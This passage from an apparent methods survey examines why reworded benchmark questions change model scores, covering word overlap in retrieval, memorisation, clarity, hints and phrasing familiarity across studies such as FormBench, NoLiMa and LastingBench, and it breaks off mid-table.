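Using a model's answers to find faulty rewordings can also remove faithful ones. If the model answers the original question correctly and the new version incorrectly, the meaning may have changed, but a faithful rewording can produce the same pattern. The comparison is supposed to measure how often faithful rewordings do this, so discarding them distorts the result.

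Discarding rewordings because a model fails them can hide a real drop in scores. Suppose that 1,000 faithful rewordings lower a model's score from 80% to 74%, because it gets 100 questions wrong that it had got right and 40 right that it had got wrong. A researcher then discards 200 questions that a second model got wrong in the new wording. Thakur and colleagues found that models largely agree on which kinds of rewording lower scores most, so the discarded questions might well include 80 of the 100 losses and only 4 of the 40 gains. Suppose the first model got 20 of the other 116 right in both versions and 96 wrong in both. On the remaining 800 questions, its score rises from 87.5% to 89.5%, so a six-point loss has become a two-point gain even though every rewording was faithful. Choosing rewordings because a model fails them exaggerates the loss.

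Li and colleagues made a similar inference about their rewriting method as a whole. They selected questions that all the models in a group had answered correctly, reworded them and gave both versions to GPT-4 Turbo. Its score fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which they took as evidence that the rewording had kept the meaning. But when they put the options before the question without changing any words, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the history questions fell by 11.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the new order affected how the model generates text, which is more plausible than a change of meaning. So a drop in score can't show that the meaning has changed. A stable score doesn't show that the meaning was kept either, since a strong model may well pick "Ladder of necessities" without difficulty.

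Checks that seem harmless can introduce the same bias. When Venugopal and colleagues built FormBench, they showed a model each original query with three passages and kept the query only if the model picked the passage it was written from. This removes queries that no passage answers, but also some that are just difficult. If applied to rephrased queries, the check would tend to remove those whose rewording made the right passage hardest to recognise. The researchers have not yet independently checked whether their rephrased queries kept their meaning, and they acknowledge that some may have lost information.

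Checking for faults only among the questions that models got wrong is also a mistake, because it removes faulty rewordings that lower the score and leaves those that raise it, such as by adding a clue. A rewriting model's refusals also depend on a question's content. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the model refused to reword 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language or other content that triggered its safety mechanisms. That is too few to change an overall score much, but a benchmark about violence or sexual health could have many more refusals.

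Benchmark authors can avoid most of this bias by checking all the rephrased questions, or a random sample, before they run the models under test. If they discard a rephrased question, they should also leave its original out of the comparison, and report how many pairs they dropped and why. Correcting a faulty question is often better than discarding it. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, the annotators corrected each rephrased question they rejected, so the study lost no items. The corrected versions are labeled, so the results can be calculated with and without them.

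## What happens to scores when questions share fewer words with their source

Almost every kind of search works better when a question shares words with its source, but some kinds benefit more than others. A search engine that only counts shared words can't use meaning to connect a question to its answer, while a language model may be able to. The same rewording should therefore lower some models' scores more than others.

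### How shared words lead a model to the answer

The patent benchmark FormBench includes a query about which "hydrophobic compounds are entrapped in wax seeded latex polymers" to make paint resist scuffing. The source passage also contains "hydrophobic compounds", "entrapped" and "wax seeded latex", so BM25 adds up the weights of these words and ranks the passage highly. Suppose a rewriter instead asks which water-repelling substances sit inside the polymer particles that protect house paint from scuffs. A chemist would still see the connection, but BM25 gives the passage no credit for "wax", "seeded", "latex" or "entrapped". "Polymer" and "paint" still match, but they also match thousands of other paint patents. BM25's benchmark score should therefore drop a lot when rewrites remove rare shared words, especially if competing passages contain the common words that remain.

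Embedding models learn from pairs of questions and passages to give matching texts similar vectors. A shared word tends to make the vectors more similar, and so do synonyms if the model has learned that they are used alike. A model is more likely to have learned this for "villain" and "bad guy" than for a specialised term that was rare in its training data. When questions share fewer words with their source, embedding models' scores should therefore fall less than BM25's, but they may still fall.

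A language model with the whole text in its input finds the relevant sentence through attention, a calculation of how much each earlier word should influence the word it is processing. If the question repeats a rare word from the text, the two occurrences are easy to connect. Without a repeated word, the model has to connect the question to the right sentence by meaning, and every other sentence on a loosely related subject is also a possible match. This should hardly matter in a single paragraph, but a longer text contains more of these possible matches.

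### FormBench: the same queries with less and less overlap

FormBench tests these predictions most directly. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the original queries from patent passages, under instructions not to quote them. Venugopal and colleagues tested 1,500 of these queries in four versions: the original, a free rewrite by GPT-4o, and two GPT-4o rewrites with targets of 75% and 50% of the original's overlap with its source passage. They ran every version on the harder of the two collections, which has almost a million passages and draws the competing passages from the same branch of chemistry.

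The test covered BM25, OpenAI's largest embedding model, and three open embedding models (Nomic, GTE-large and Qwen3). It included the open models both as released and after further training on other FormBench queries ("tuned" in the table). Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Original | Free rewrite | 75% target | 50% target | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, tuned | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.267 | 0.216 | −48% |
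| Nomic, tuned | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.193 | −49% |
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.135 | 0.085 | −77% |
| GTE-large, tuned | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.257 | 0.211 | −43% |
| Qwen3 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.123 | −48% |
| GTE-large | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.117 | −45% |
| Nomic | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.096 | 0.073 | −52% |
| OpenAI-3-large | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.006 | −33% |

As average overlap fell from 0.687 to 0.264, BM25 lost 77% of its score and the six open models lost between 43% and 52%. BM25 dropped from third place to sixth, behind all three tuned models and two of the untuned ones. The best model, tuned Qwen3, scored 1.10 times as high as BM25 on the original queries and 2.53 times as high on the final versions.

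The wording also affected how the embedding models compared. Tuned Nomic was slightly ahead of tuned GTE-large on the original queries and slightly behind it on the final versions. Tuned Qwen3's lead over GTE-large shrank from 0.046, a fairly clear win, to 0.005, almost a tie.

BM25's score fell by 77%, while the overlap between queries and their source passages fell by 62%. The score can fall further than the overlap because a search engine ranks passages against each other. For every query, FormBench has a near miss, a passage from a different patent that mentions many of the same substances. Rewriting also lowered the average overlap with the near miss, from 0.282 to 0.127. The right passage's lead over the near miss fell from 0.405 to 0.137, or by 66%, and many other passages in the collection could also outrank the right one.

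The free rewrite had a much smaller effect. It lowered the six open models' scores by 7% to 10% and BM25's by 22%, enough to move BM25 from third place to fourth. Most of the loss appeared only when the rewriter had to meet an overlap target, so a benchmark author who only asked a model for one paraphrase of each question would have concluded that wording mattered little for embedding models.

OpenAI's model scored close to zero in every version, so its 33% drop means little. It gave nearly the same similarity score to all passages in this field of chemistry, however the query was worded.

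### Did the embedding models lose shared words or information?

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the drop in all six open models to "a common cost of the rewritten queries", and attribute only BM25's additional loss to its reliance on exact words. The scores fit this explanation quite well. If the rewriter had damaged about half of the queries so badly that no model could find the passage, every model would have lost about half its score, however it searches.

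But the results also fit the explanation that embedding models all use shared words to a similar extent. The six results come from only three models, each tested twice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers themselves attribute untuned Nomic's success on the paint query to specific terms in the query, including "wax seeded latex" and "entrapped", which the passage also contains. This is an interpretation of one result, since they did not test the effect of removing these terms one at a time.

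The results of the free rewrite also fit poorly with the explanation that any rewrite by GPT-4o lowers scores in itself. If it did, most of the drop should have appeared in the first version, but the open models lost no more than about a tenth of their scores there. The larger losses came as GPT-4o removed more shared words.

Removing more shared words can also remove more information. In the invented rewrite of the paint query, "polymer particles" covers many more products than "wax seeded latex" does. Without an independent check of whether the rewritten queries kept their meaning, comparing the four versions can't separate the effect of sharing fewer words from the effect of losing information.

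The results put rough limits on how much the loss of shared words lowered scores. BM25 kept 23% of its score, and the six open embedding models kept 52% on average. If damaged queries caused all of the drop common to both, the loss of shared words removed about 57% of what remained of BM25's score after the damage and had no effect on the embedding models. If the rewriter damaged no queries, lower overlap explains BM25's entire 77% loss and all of the 43% to 52% that the embedding models lost. In both cases BM25 relied on shared words more than the embedding models did, but the effect on the embedding models could be anything from zero to about half their scores. A control rephrasing that rewrites the query but keeps the shared words would narrow this range.

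### Reworded questions about company documents

In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, published three months before FormBench, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that BM25 still outperformed embedding search when questions were reworded. They ran 500 questions on a fictional company's emails, tickets, chats and other documents, in collections that grew from 1,144 documents to 511,959. In the largest collection, BM25 scored 50.5%, compared with 29.9% for embedding search and 30.7% for an agent, a language model that looked through the files with search tools. The score is the share of expected facts that an answer contains, or zero if the answer as a whole is wrong.

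Wang and colleagues suspected that the questions favoured BM25, because many contain exact names and terms, and the collection includes decoy documents on the right subject but with the wrong version, date or decision. To test this, they reworded about 150 questions and ran them on two of the smallest collections. BM25 still beat embedding search, by 63.9% to 51.8% in the smallest, and they concluded that its advantage persists when the wording changes.

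They did not print the original scores for the same questions beside the reworded ones. Two sets of scores elsewhere in the paper come close. One covers all 500 questions, and the other covers a sample of 150 that may or may not be the sample they reworded. These are the figures for the smallest collection, in percent:

| Method | Original, all 500 | Original, sample of 150 | Reworded, about 150 |
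|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 63.9 |
| File-searching agent | 77.4 | 87.1 | 73.3 |
| Embedding search | 58.1 | not given | 51.8 |

Depending on the comparison, BM25 lost about 11 or 17 points and the agent lost 4 or 14. Two systems that search a graph of names and relations lost about 8 to 10 points in a slightly larger collection. So rewording probably lowered scores for all the systems, although the paper discusses only the ranking.

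It is much less clear that BM25 lost more than embedding search. Compared with their scores on all 500 questions, embedding search lost 6 points and BM25 lost 11. But for a sample of about 150 questions in the original wording, the paper reports only a score of 70.0% for embedding search with ten retrieved pieces of text, instead of the usual five. If five pieces had done nearly as well, as they did for BM25, embedding search also lost roughly 17 points.

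The agent's search tool, like BM25, finds only literal matches. It lists the files that contain a given string, but the agent chooses the string and can try another if the first one fails, so it doesn't need the question's own words if it can guess which words the document uses. In the smallest collection, the agent led BM25 by 2.7 points on all 500 questions, 5.8 on the sample of 150 and 9.4 on the reworded questions. This is only weak evidence that the agent coped better with rewording, because the questions and scoring sessions also differed.

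These results are compatible with FormBench, where BM25 scored below two untuned embedding models after rewriting. The smallest company collection has 2,018 pieces of text, compared with almost a million passages in FormBench, so the few words a reworded question still shares with its source may be enough to find it. Wang and colleagues also don't report word overlap for the reworded questions, which may have kept most of their names. They did not run the reworded questions on a large collection, so their main conclusion, that BM25 is the best default for large collections, is based on tests in the original wording.

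### When the names and dates stay

The pilot for QO-BENCH, the benchmark of questions about company news, found no loss in recall, the share of the correct items that a system returned. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 change the sentence structure of 90 questions, five from each of the templates that had generated the originals. They then compared two systems that used the same language model to write answers. One received the news articles that contained the answer, and the other searched 22,984 articles using both BM25 and an embedding model.

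Recall rose from 48.0% to 48.8% for the system that received the articles and from 13.1% to 15.8% for the one that searched. Zhang and colleagues regard both changes as noise and conclude that the template phrasing had not inflated the scores. The largest change in any group of questions was the search system's 11.7-point gain on simple lookups. That group had only 15 questions, so the gain amounts to less than two questions.

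The conclusion is reasonable for sentence structure, but the pilot provides little evidence about the effect of lower overlap. GPT-5.5 had to keep the dates, stock symbols and other fixed terms. A search system would use these words to find the right articles, and they are rare enough to make up most of a question's weight in BM25. The system that received the articles didn't need to search for them. FormBench's rewriter could replace the specific terms, and had to replace many of them to reach its targets. Together, the two studies suggest that changing the sentence structure does little harm to a search as long as the identifying words stay, though 90 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

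### Adding shared words instead of removing them

Researchers can also test the shortcut in the opposite direction, by increasing the overlap. Bandel and colleagues did this in 2022 for ALSQA, the set of reading questions for which they developed their overlap measure. They picked questions with an overlap of 0.4 or less from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Trained workers then reworded each question to raise its overlap above 0.85 without changing its meaning, using an interface that highlighted the words that already matched. Workers could skip a question if they found no suitable rewording, but they skipped fewer than 10%. The finished set has 365 questions.

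The task was to decide whether the passage answers the question. A model that treats shared words as a sign of an answer will do well on the answerable questions and badly on the unanswerable ones. In one passage, Edward the Confessor makes a man named Ralph the earl of Hereford. The reworded question, "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?", shares most of its words with the passage, but the passage doesn't answer it.

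The smallest version of ELECTRA, a 2020 language model, was right on 89.5% of the answerable questions but only 31.4% of the unanswerable ones. The largest version was also right on 89.5% of the answerable questions, but on 71.4% of the unanswerable ones. Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on shared words. The difference between the versions is too large to be due to chance in a set of 365 questions, but both are tiny by current standards.

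Bandel and colleagues scored only the reworded questions, so these figures don't show how the rewording affected scores. ELECTRA may have scored lower on the unanswerable questions in their original wording too. The original questions are public, so anyone could test the model on both versions.

Such a comparison would be valuable because the two effects of rewording should move scores in opposite directions. Rewriting a question can damage it, which lowers scores, while sharing more words with the passage should raise scores on answerable questions. In FormBench, damage and the change in shared words both lower scores, so they are hard to tell apart. If scores on the answerable ALSQA questions rose after rewording, damaged questions could not be the reason. Scores might also fall, since workers who had to use the passage's words sometimes wrote clumsy questions, such as one with the ungrammatical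 opening "What one of the most important naval bases".

### NoLiMa: no shared words, and an extra inference

The usual test of how well language models read long texts is to hide one sentence in a long unrelated text and ask a question about it. In many versions, the question repeats words from the hidden sentence. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that share as few words as possible with the hidden sentence. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden.

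Scores fell steeply as the texts got longer. At 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 11 of the models in *NoLiMa* scored less than half their short-text scores. The score of GPT-4o, one of the best models, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention mechanism, which they say works less well in long texts when there are no literal matches between the question and the text.

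This explanation is uncertain because the Dresden question also requires the model to know where the Semper Opera House is. If the question asked who lives next to the Semper Opera House, it would share several words with the hidden sentence, but it would no longer require any inference. Either the low overlap or the extra inference could therefore cause a low score on NoLiMa. Later studies that reused the benchmark help separate the two effects.

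Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, tested two versions of Claude on NoLiMa with texts of several lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94.7% with texts of 250 tokens and 45.6% with 32,000. It could evidently make the inference in most cases, so its lower score on long texts must come mainly from difficulty finding the relevant sentence or connecting it to the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 81.2% to 32.7%. It failed almost a fifth of the questions even with hardly any text to search, which suggests that the inference itself was sometimes the problem. When the researchers added category definitions based on the benchmark's own keywords to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose by 10 points on the shortest texts but by less than 4 on the longest.

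*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that two small open models lost more than twice as many percentage points on NoLiMa as on an ordinary question-answering task when the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa and from 86.4% to 77.0% on the ordinary task. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa and from 85.2% to 75.4% on the ordinary task. This suggests that longer contexts do more harm when questions share fewer words with their source, but the two tasks differ in other ways that could also explain the gap.

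The same study changed how the models handle the positions of words in a text. On NoLiMa texts of 4,000 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5%. The change gave the model no new facts, so missing knowledge probably didn't cause those roughly 20 percentage points of failures.

The inference a question requires has a large effect of its own, at least on embedding search. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a NoLiMa text that mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. One question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals. Another asks which character cannot eat Brandade, which also requires knowing that the dish contains fish. Neither question shares a word with the sentence about Stuart, so word overlap cannot explain any difference in their results.

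Banerjee and colleagues measured how much text an OpenAI embedding model had to retrieve to be sure of including the right sentence. For questions like the one about Brandade, it had to retrieve about a fifth of the text, whether the text was 10,000 characters long (1,900 retrieved) or a million (more than 202,000). It needed much less for questions like the one about fish-based meals. Questions with zero overlap can evidently differ greatly in difficulty, so NoLiMa scores don't measure the effect of overlap alone.

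In another version of the test, a second sentence in the text states the missing fact, such as what Brandade is made of, and the models have to cite the lines that support their answers. The added sentence presumably repeats the name of the dish from the question, while the sentence about Stuart still shares no words with the question. If models depend on shared words, they should cite the added sentence more often than the one about Stuart.

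Some models cited the added sentence more often than the original one. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the added sentence in 88.4% of cases and the original in 54.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, citing the added sentence in 21.4% of cases and the original in 64.6%. It may have answered from prior knowledge of what Brandade contains, so a missing citation doesn't prove that a model failed to find the sentence.

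More capable models did well on both. In texts of up to a million characters, GPT-5 cited the original sentence, which shared no words with the question, in 95.1% of cases and the added one, which supplied the missing link, in 98.6%; Gemini 3 Flash cited them in 99.5% and 99.8%. GLM-5.2, an open model, cited them in 78.5% and 85.2% of cases and answered 79% of the questions correctly. These tests used only four hidden sentences, all related to fish or milk, so they cover a small part of NoLiMa.

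## Other reasons a rephrased question can be easier or harder

Rewording can change a score even when a model has no source text to search. The model may have memorized the original question in training. The new wording may also be clearer or vaguer than the old one, or closer to the kind of text the model trained on. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern of scores, but most published comparisons lack the extra test needed to distinguish them.

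### Memory can survive a new wording

If new wording stops a contaminated model from recalling answers, rephrasing should lower its scores on published questions but have little or no effect on questions that were still unpublished when the developers collected the training data.

The size of the drop depends on how closely the memory is tied to the wording. To test this, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on reworded test questions and then tested it on the originals. One example comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" in the original and "produce 16 eggs each day" in the reworded version. The other numbers also stay the same. These are the scores on the original questions, in percent:

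| Extra training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 28.7 |
| The test questions themselves | 100 | 100 |
| Reworded questions, original options | 89.9 | no options |
| Reworded questions and options | 85.9 | 95.3 |
| Questions and options in Chinese | 80.9 | not given |

Rewording the training questions reduced the gain from memorization, but most of it remained. On MMLU, training on fully reworded questions raised the score by 31.1 points, or 69% of the gain from training on the exact questions. On GSM8K, the share was 93%, perhaps because the unchanged numbers were enough for the model to recall the answer.

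When a benchmark author rewords published questions, the situation is reversed, because the training data contains the original wording and the test uses the new one. If memory carries over equally well in that direction, a model that had memorised GSM8K would score about 95% on the reworded version, five points lower than on the original. That drop would hint at contamination, but without contamination the model would have scored only 29%. So a model may have memorised a benchmark even if rewording lowers its score only slightly or not at all. This is an extreme case, since the models went through the MMLU questions 16 times, whereas in ordinary training a benchmark question is a tiny part of the data.

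New questions are also a less reliable comparison than they seem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, and the gain was similar whether the copies were exact or reworded. The training material included worked solutions by a stronger model, so Olmo 3 could learn how to solve this type of puzzle as well as memorise particular answers.

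Even light contamination can produce the effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in 10,000 items in real training data reword a benchmark problem. When they trained models with reworded duplicates at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Because this kind of gain extends to new questions of the same type, rewording the benchmark can't remove it, and comparing scores with those on new questions can't reveal it.

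On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised scores by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other. Only the five-point difference depends on having seen those particular puzzles. If rewording them erased the model's memory of them but left its general skill intact, the score on the trained half should fall by about five points, less than half of the 11.5-point gain.

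### LastingBench: equivalent and contradictory questions

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, looked for signs of memorisation in existing models, using questions about long texts. They ran three tests:

- They removed the text and checked whether the model could still answer.
- They had GPT-4o reword each question without changing its meaning.
- They had GPT-4o change the question so that it contradicted the original, and counted how often the model still gave the original answer. The model was allowed to say that it did not know.

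The table gives results for seven models, in percent, on two benchmarks whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Model | 2WikiMQA, no text | 2WikiMQA, original | 2WikiMQA, reworded | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, reworded | HotpotQA, old answer to contradictory question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 83 | 50 | 64 | 57 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28 | 83 | 58 | 64 | 52 | 21 |
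| DeepSeek-V3 | 33 | 72 | 67 | 71 | 62 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 72 | 72 | 69 | 57 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28 | 61 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 37 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63 | 40 |
| Phi-4 | 35 | 63 | 80 | 57 | 62 | 34 |

Memorisation may explain Qwen3-8B's 33-point drop on 2WikiMQA, as Fang and colleagues suggest, but it fits the other results poorly. GPT-4o and Phi-4 answered the most 2WikiMQA questions without the text, so if memorisation were the cause, rewording should have lowered their scores the most. Instead, GPT-4o's score stayed the same and Phi-4's rose by 17 points. Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-4 often gave the old answer to contradictory HotpotQA questions, but they were the only two of the nine models tested whose scores rose on the reworded HotpotQA questions.

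Being unable to recall a memorised answer can't make a question easier, so something else about the rewording must have raised Phi-4's score by 17 points. It could also have lowered other models' scores. GPT-4o may have made some questions clearer and others vaguer, or changed their meaning. The scoring may also have affected the results. On the original 2WikiMQA questions, Phi-4 has an exact-match score of 63% but an F1 of 23%. This would be impossible if exact match were strict, because every exact match counts fully towards F1. The scoring program presumably accepts any reply that contains the correct answer, in which case a wording that prompts longer replies could raise the score.

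The other two tests don't prove memorisation of the questions either. A model that answers without the text may have learned the fact from Wikipedia without ever having seen the benchmark. In the contradictory test, the text provided still contains the old answer. If "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" became "Who refused to go to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", a model that overlooked the change could still find "students" in the passage.

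Fang and colleagues combine the tests into a rule for identifying questions that leaked into training data. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, the rule classified between 61% and 81% of the questions in four benchmarks as leaked. According to the paper's text, a wrong answer to the reworded question counts as a sign of leakage only if the model answered the original correctly. The published pseudocode omits this condition. If the program did too, it also counted wrong answers as signs of leakage when the question was too hard for the model in either wording.

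The study has no set of new questions for comparison. Suppose GPT-4o rewords 500 published questions and 500 new ones of the same kind, and a model's score falls nine points on the published questions and seven on the new ones. Memorisation could then explain only two of the nine points, because the model would not have seen the new questions before.

### Clearer wording or more information?

A vague question can have several reasonable answers, only one of which is in the answer key. Making it clearer should raise most models' scores, while clarifying a question that was already clear should have little effect. Making a question vaguer, as when the BenchDrift problem about books referred to "the next book", should lower most models' scores.

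*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) reports that rewriting questions to make them less ambiguous raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points across many models and benchmarks. For example, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 13.9% to 37.2% on a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many subjects.

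The "answer-free context" in the title is a background text from which a language model had removed the answer. But the rewriting model also received the correct answer, with instructions to fill in background information and state assumptions without giving the answer away. Another model then discarded any rewrite that gave away more than the original question had. So the rewritten questions contained additional information, which the rewriting model chose with access to the answer.

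In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks what kind of lasers use crystals of zinc sulfide, and the rewritten question asks in which "portion of the electromagnetic spectrum" these lasers generally operate. The background text says only that such crystals "are used in lasers" and does not mention the spectrum, so the rewriting model probably took this detail from the correct answer. "What kind" could refer to a laser's power, material or purpose, but the new question has only a few possible answers, such as infrared or ultraviolet, which makes guessing much easier.

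Majurski and Matuszek also gave models the original question together with the background text, which is the best test of whether clearer wording helps beyond the added information. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions and several newly generated benchmarks, models did not consistently score higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals with background. The added information may therefore explain most of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

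On most of the older, more factual benchmarks, models scored higher on rewritten questions than on the originals with background text. Majurski and Matuszek treat the two versions as containing the same information and attribute the gain to the rewriting itself. However, only the rewriting model had been given the correct answer. When the models under test reworded each question themselves before answering it, the gain disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering have to be separate steps. But a model that was about to answer a question presumably wasn't given the correct answer, which would also explain the result. Repeating the main experiment with a rewriting model that is given only the question and the background text would show which explanation is right.

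A second study has the same limitation but states it more clearly. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to find questions that lack the details needed for a unique answer. It flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in four benchmarks. The researchers had other models rewrite these questions with the correct answer in view, and they describe the resulting scores as an upper bound. These are the F1 scores on the flagged questions, in percent:

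| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |

TriviaQA's quiz questions usually give enough detail for a unique answer. The dataset had the smallest share of flagged questions and the smallest gains, as one would expect if greater clarity caused the gains. But the models already scored about 76% on it, so they also had less room to improve.

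The question in the paper's title shows why it matters that the rewriting model saw the answer. GPT-4o answered "Leicester City", but the answer key has "Manchester City". In English football, the Championship is the second division, and Manchester City plays in the first. Without the key, a rewriting model could specify the second division just as reasonably as the first, which would make the key wrong. A model that has seen the key will specify the first, so some of the gain comes from changing the question to fit the key.

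Huang and colleagues checked whether the rewritten questions contained words from the correct answers. The rewrites often shared significantly more words with the answers than the originals did, but the overlap stayed below 0.1 on all measures. Copied words are therefore unlikely to explain the gains, but the rewrites could still contain hints like the one in the zinc sulfide example. One way to measure the effect of such hints would be to have the same model rewrite questions that were already clear, again with the answers in view. If scores on those questions also rose, improved clarity could not fully explain the gains.

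### Machine rewrites of questions about sound

Language models learn which words tend to follow which, so they assign a higher probability to phrasing that was common in their training data. *Adam's Law* (2026) argues that questions in more frequent wording also get better answers. The paper's theorems, which rest on several assumptions, show only that models assign a higher probability to the more frequent wording. Whether the higher probability leads to more correct answers has to be tested.

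If familiar phrasing helps, a rewording could raise or lower scores depending on whether it is more or less familiar than the original. Changing "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" replaces a common phrase with one that a model has probably rarely encountered in training. But when a language model rewords an awkward question, the result may be more familiar to other language models.

This may have happened in Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025), in *MMAU-Pro*, a benchmark of 5,305 questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Experts wrote the original questions. The researchers had Qwen3 reword them, then had GPT-4o write another version that differed from both. The prompts told both models to keep the meaning and add no information. Two audio models then answered all three versions, with these scores in percent:

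| Model | Original | Qwen3 rewording | GPT-4o rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-MM | 37.5 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 43.4 | 48.2 | 48.6 |

Kumar and colleagues think the new phrasing contained cues that led the models to the correct answer without careful listening. In a separate experiment, they replaced the recordings with random noise, and Phi4-MM still answered 34.9% of the questions correctly, well above the 23.4% expected from guessing. They report this experiment only for the benchmark's original wording, so the cause of the gain remains unknown. Repeating it with the reworded questions would test their explanation. If the rewordings contain more cues, they should also raise scores when the model hears only noise. If scores rise only with the real recordings, the new wording probably helped the models understand what to listen for.

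A rephrased question may also be easier because it is clearer. One question in the benchmark asks for the "selling point" of a guitar solo, and the correct option describes an aspect of its sound. A rewording that asked for the solo's most distinctive feature would be easier for a person to understand too.

The gains may also be less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two models score 38.7% and 46.1% on the benchmark, which is 1.2 and 2.7 points higher than their original scores in the rewording experiment. These differences, whatever their cause, equal about a third of Phi4-MM's gain from GPT-4o's rewording and half of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's.

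### Training two models on the same content in different words

Changing the training data while keeping the benchmark fixed is a better test of familiarity, because no rewriter can make the questions clearer or add hints. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* describes such an experiment with two small models of one billion parameters each. One was trained on English web pages, and the other on the same pages after a language model had translated them into Spanish and back. Both were then tested on the same benchmarks in the original English.

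The model trained on the original pages scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the model trained on the translations scored 70.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, they scored 44.5% and 40.1%. Scores varied much less than this across repeated training runs of the first model. The translations may have garbled some facts, so the second model could have learned less, but a further test suggests that wording was the main cause.

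That test depends on how the researchers score multiple-choice questions. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's words as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. The model doesn't write an answer. In a question about ecological relationships, the model gave the correct option, "parasite-host", a log-probability of −4.2, or about 1.5%. It chose "mutualism", which had a log-probability of −3.6, or 2.7%. When the researchers reworded the correct option as "parasitism", its log-probability rose to −0.5, or 61%.

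The paper's proposed method, ParaEval, gives every option several wordings and scores it by the most probable one:

score of an option = max over its wordings w of log P(w | question)

With this scoring, the gap between the two models shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1 on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag, the first model had led by 4.4 points, but now the second led by 1.3. If the second model had simply learned fewer facts, better wordings would probably not have closed the gap.

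Choosing the best of several wordings for only the correct option raises scores; on ARC-Easy, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 79.9%. ParaEval also chooses the best wording for the wrong options, so accuracy can rise or fall. Averaged over three training runs, the first model's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 41.3% on HellaSwag and rose from 38.6% to 39.8% on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. In one ARC-Easy question, the model chose the correct option, "the direction of the motion", until ParaEval shortened a long-winded wrong option to "distance traveled", to which the model assigned a higher probability.

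These results are about the wording of answer options, and the wording of questions may have a different effect. When a model writes its own answer, scoring doesn't involve comparing the probabilities of fixed options, so unfamiliar wording in the question can affect the score only by changing what the model writes.

The researchers came closer to testing rephrased questions when they translated whole benchmarks into Spanish and back. Models of three sizes, all trained on ordinary English, lost 1.5 to 3.7 points on HellaSwag and 1.1 to 3.1 on TriviaQA, but gained 0.5 to 1.3 on Natural Questions. The losses could come from unfamiliar phrasing or from translation errors. Testing the model trained on back-translated pages could help separate the two, because errors should lower its score as well, but the phrasing should be familiar to it and might even help.

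### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these effects can occur in the same rewording and cancel each other out. Suppose a model loses four points on published questions because it no longer recalls the answers, but gains four because the new wording is clearer, so its score stays the same. On new questions reworded in the same way, its score would rise by four points from the clearer wording alone. The table lists the observation that would best identify each cause, provided the test has enough questions to rule out random flips.

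| Cause | Expected effect of rewording | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
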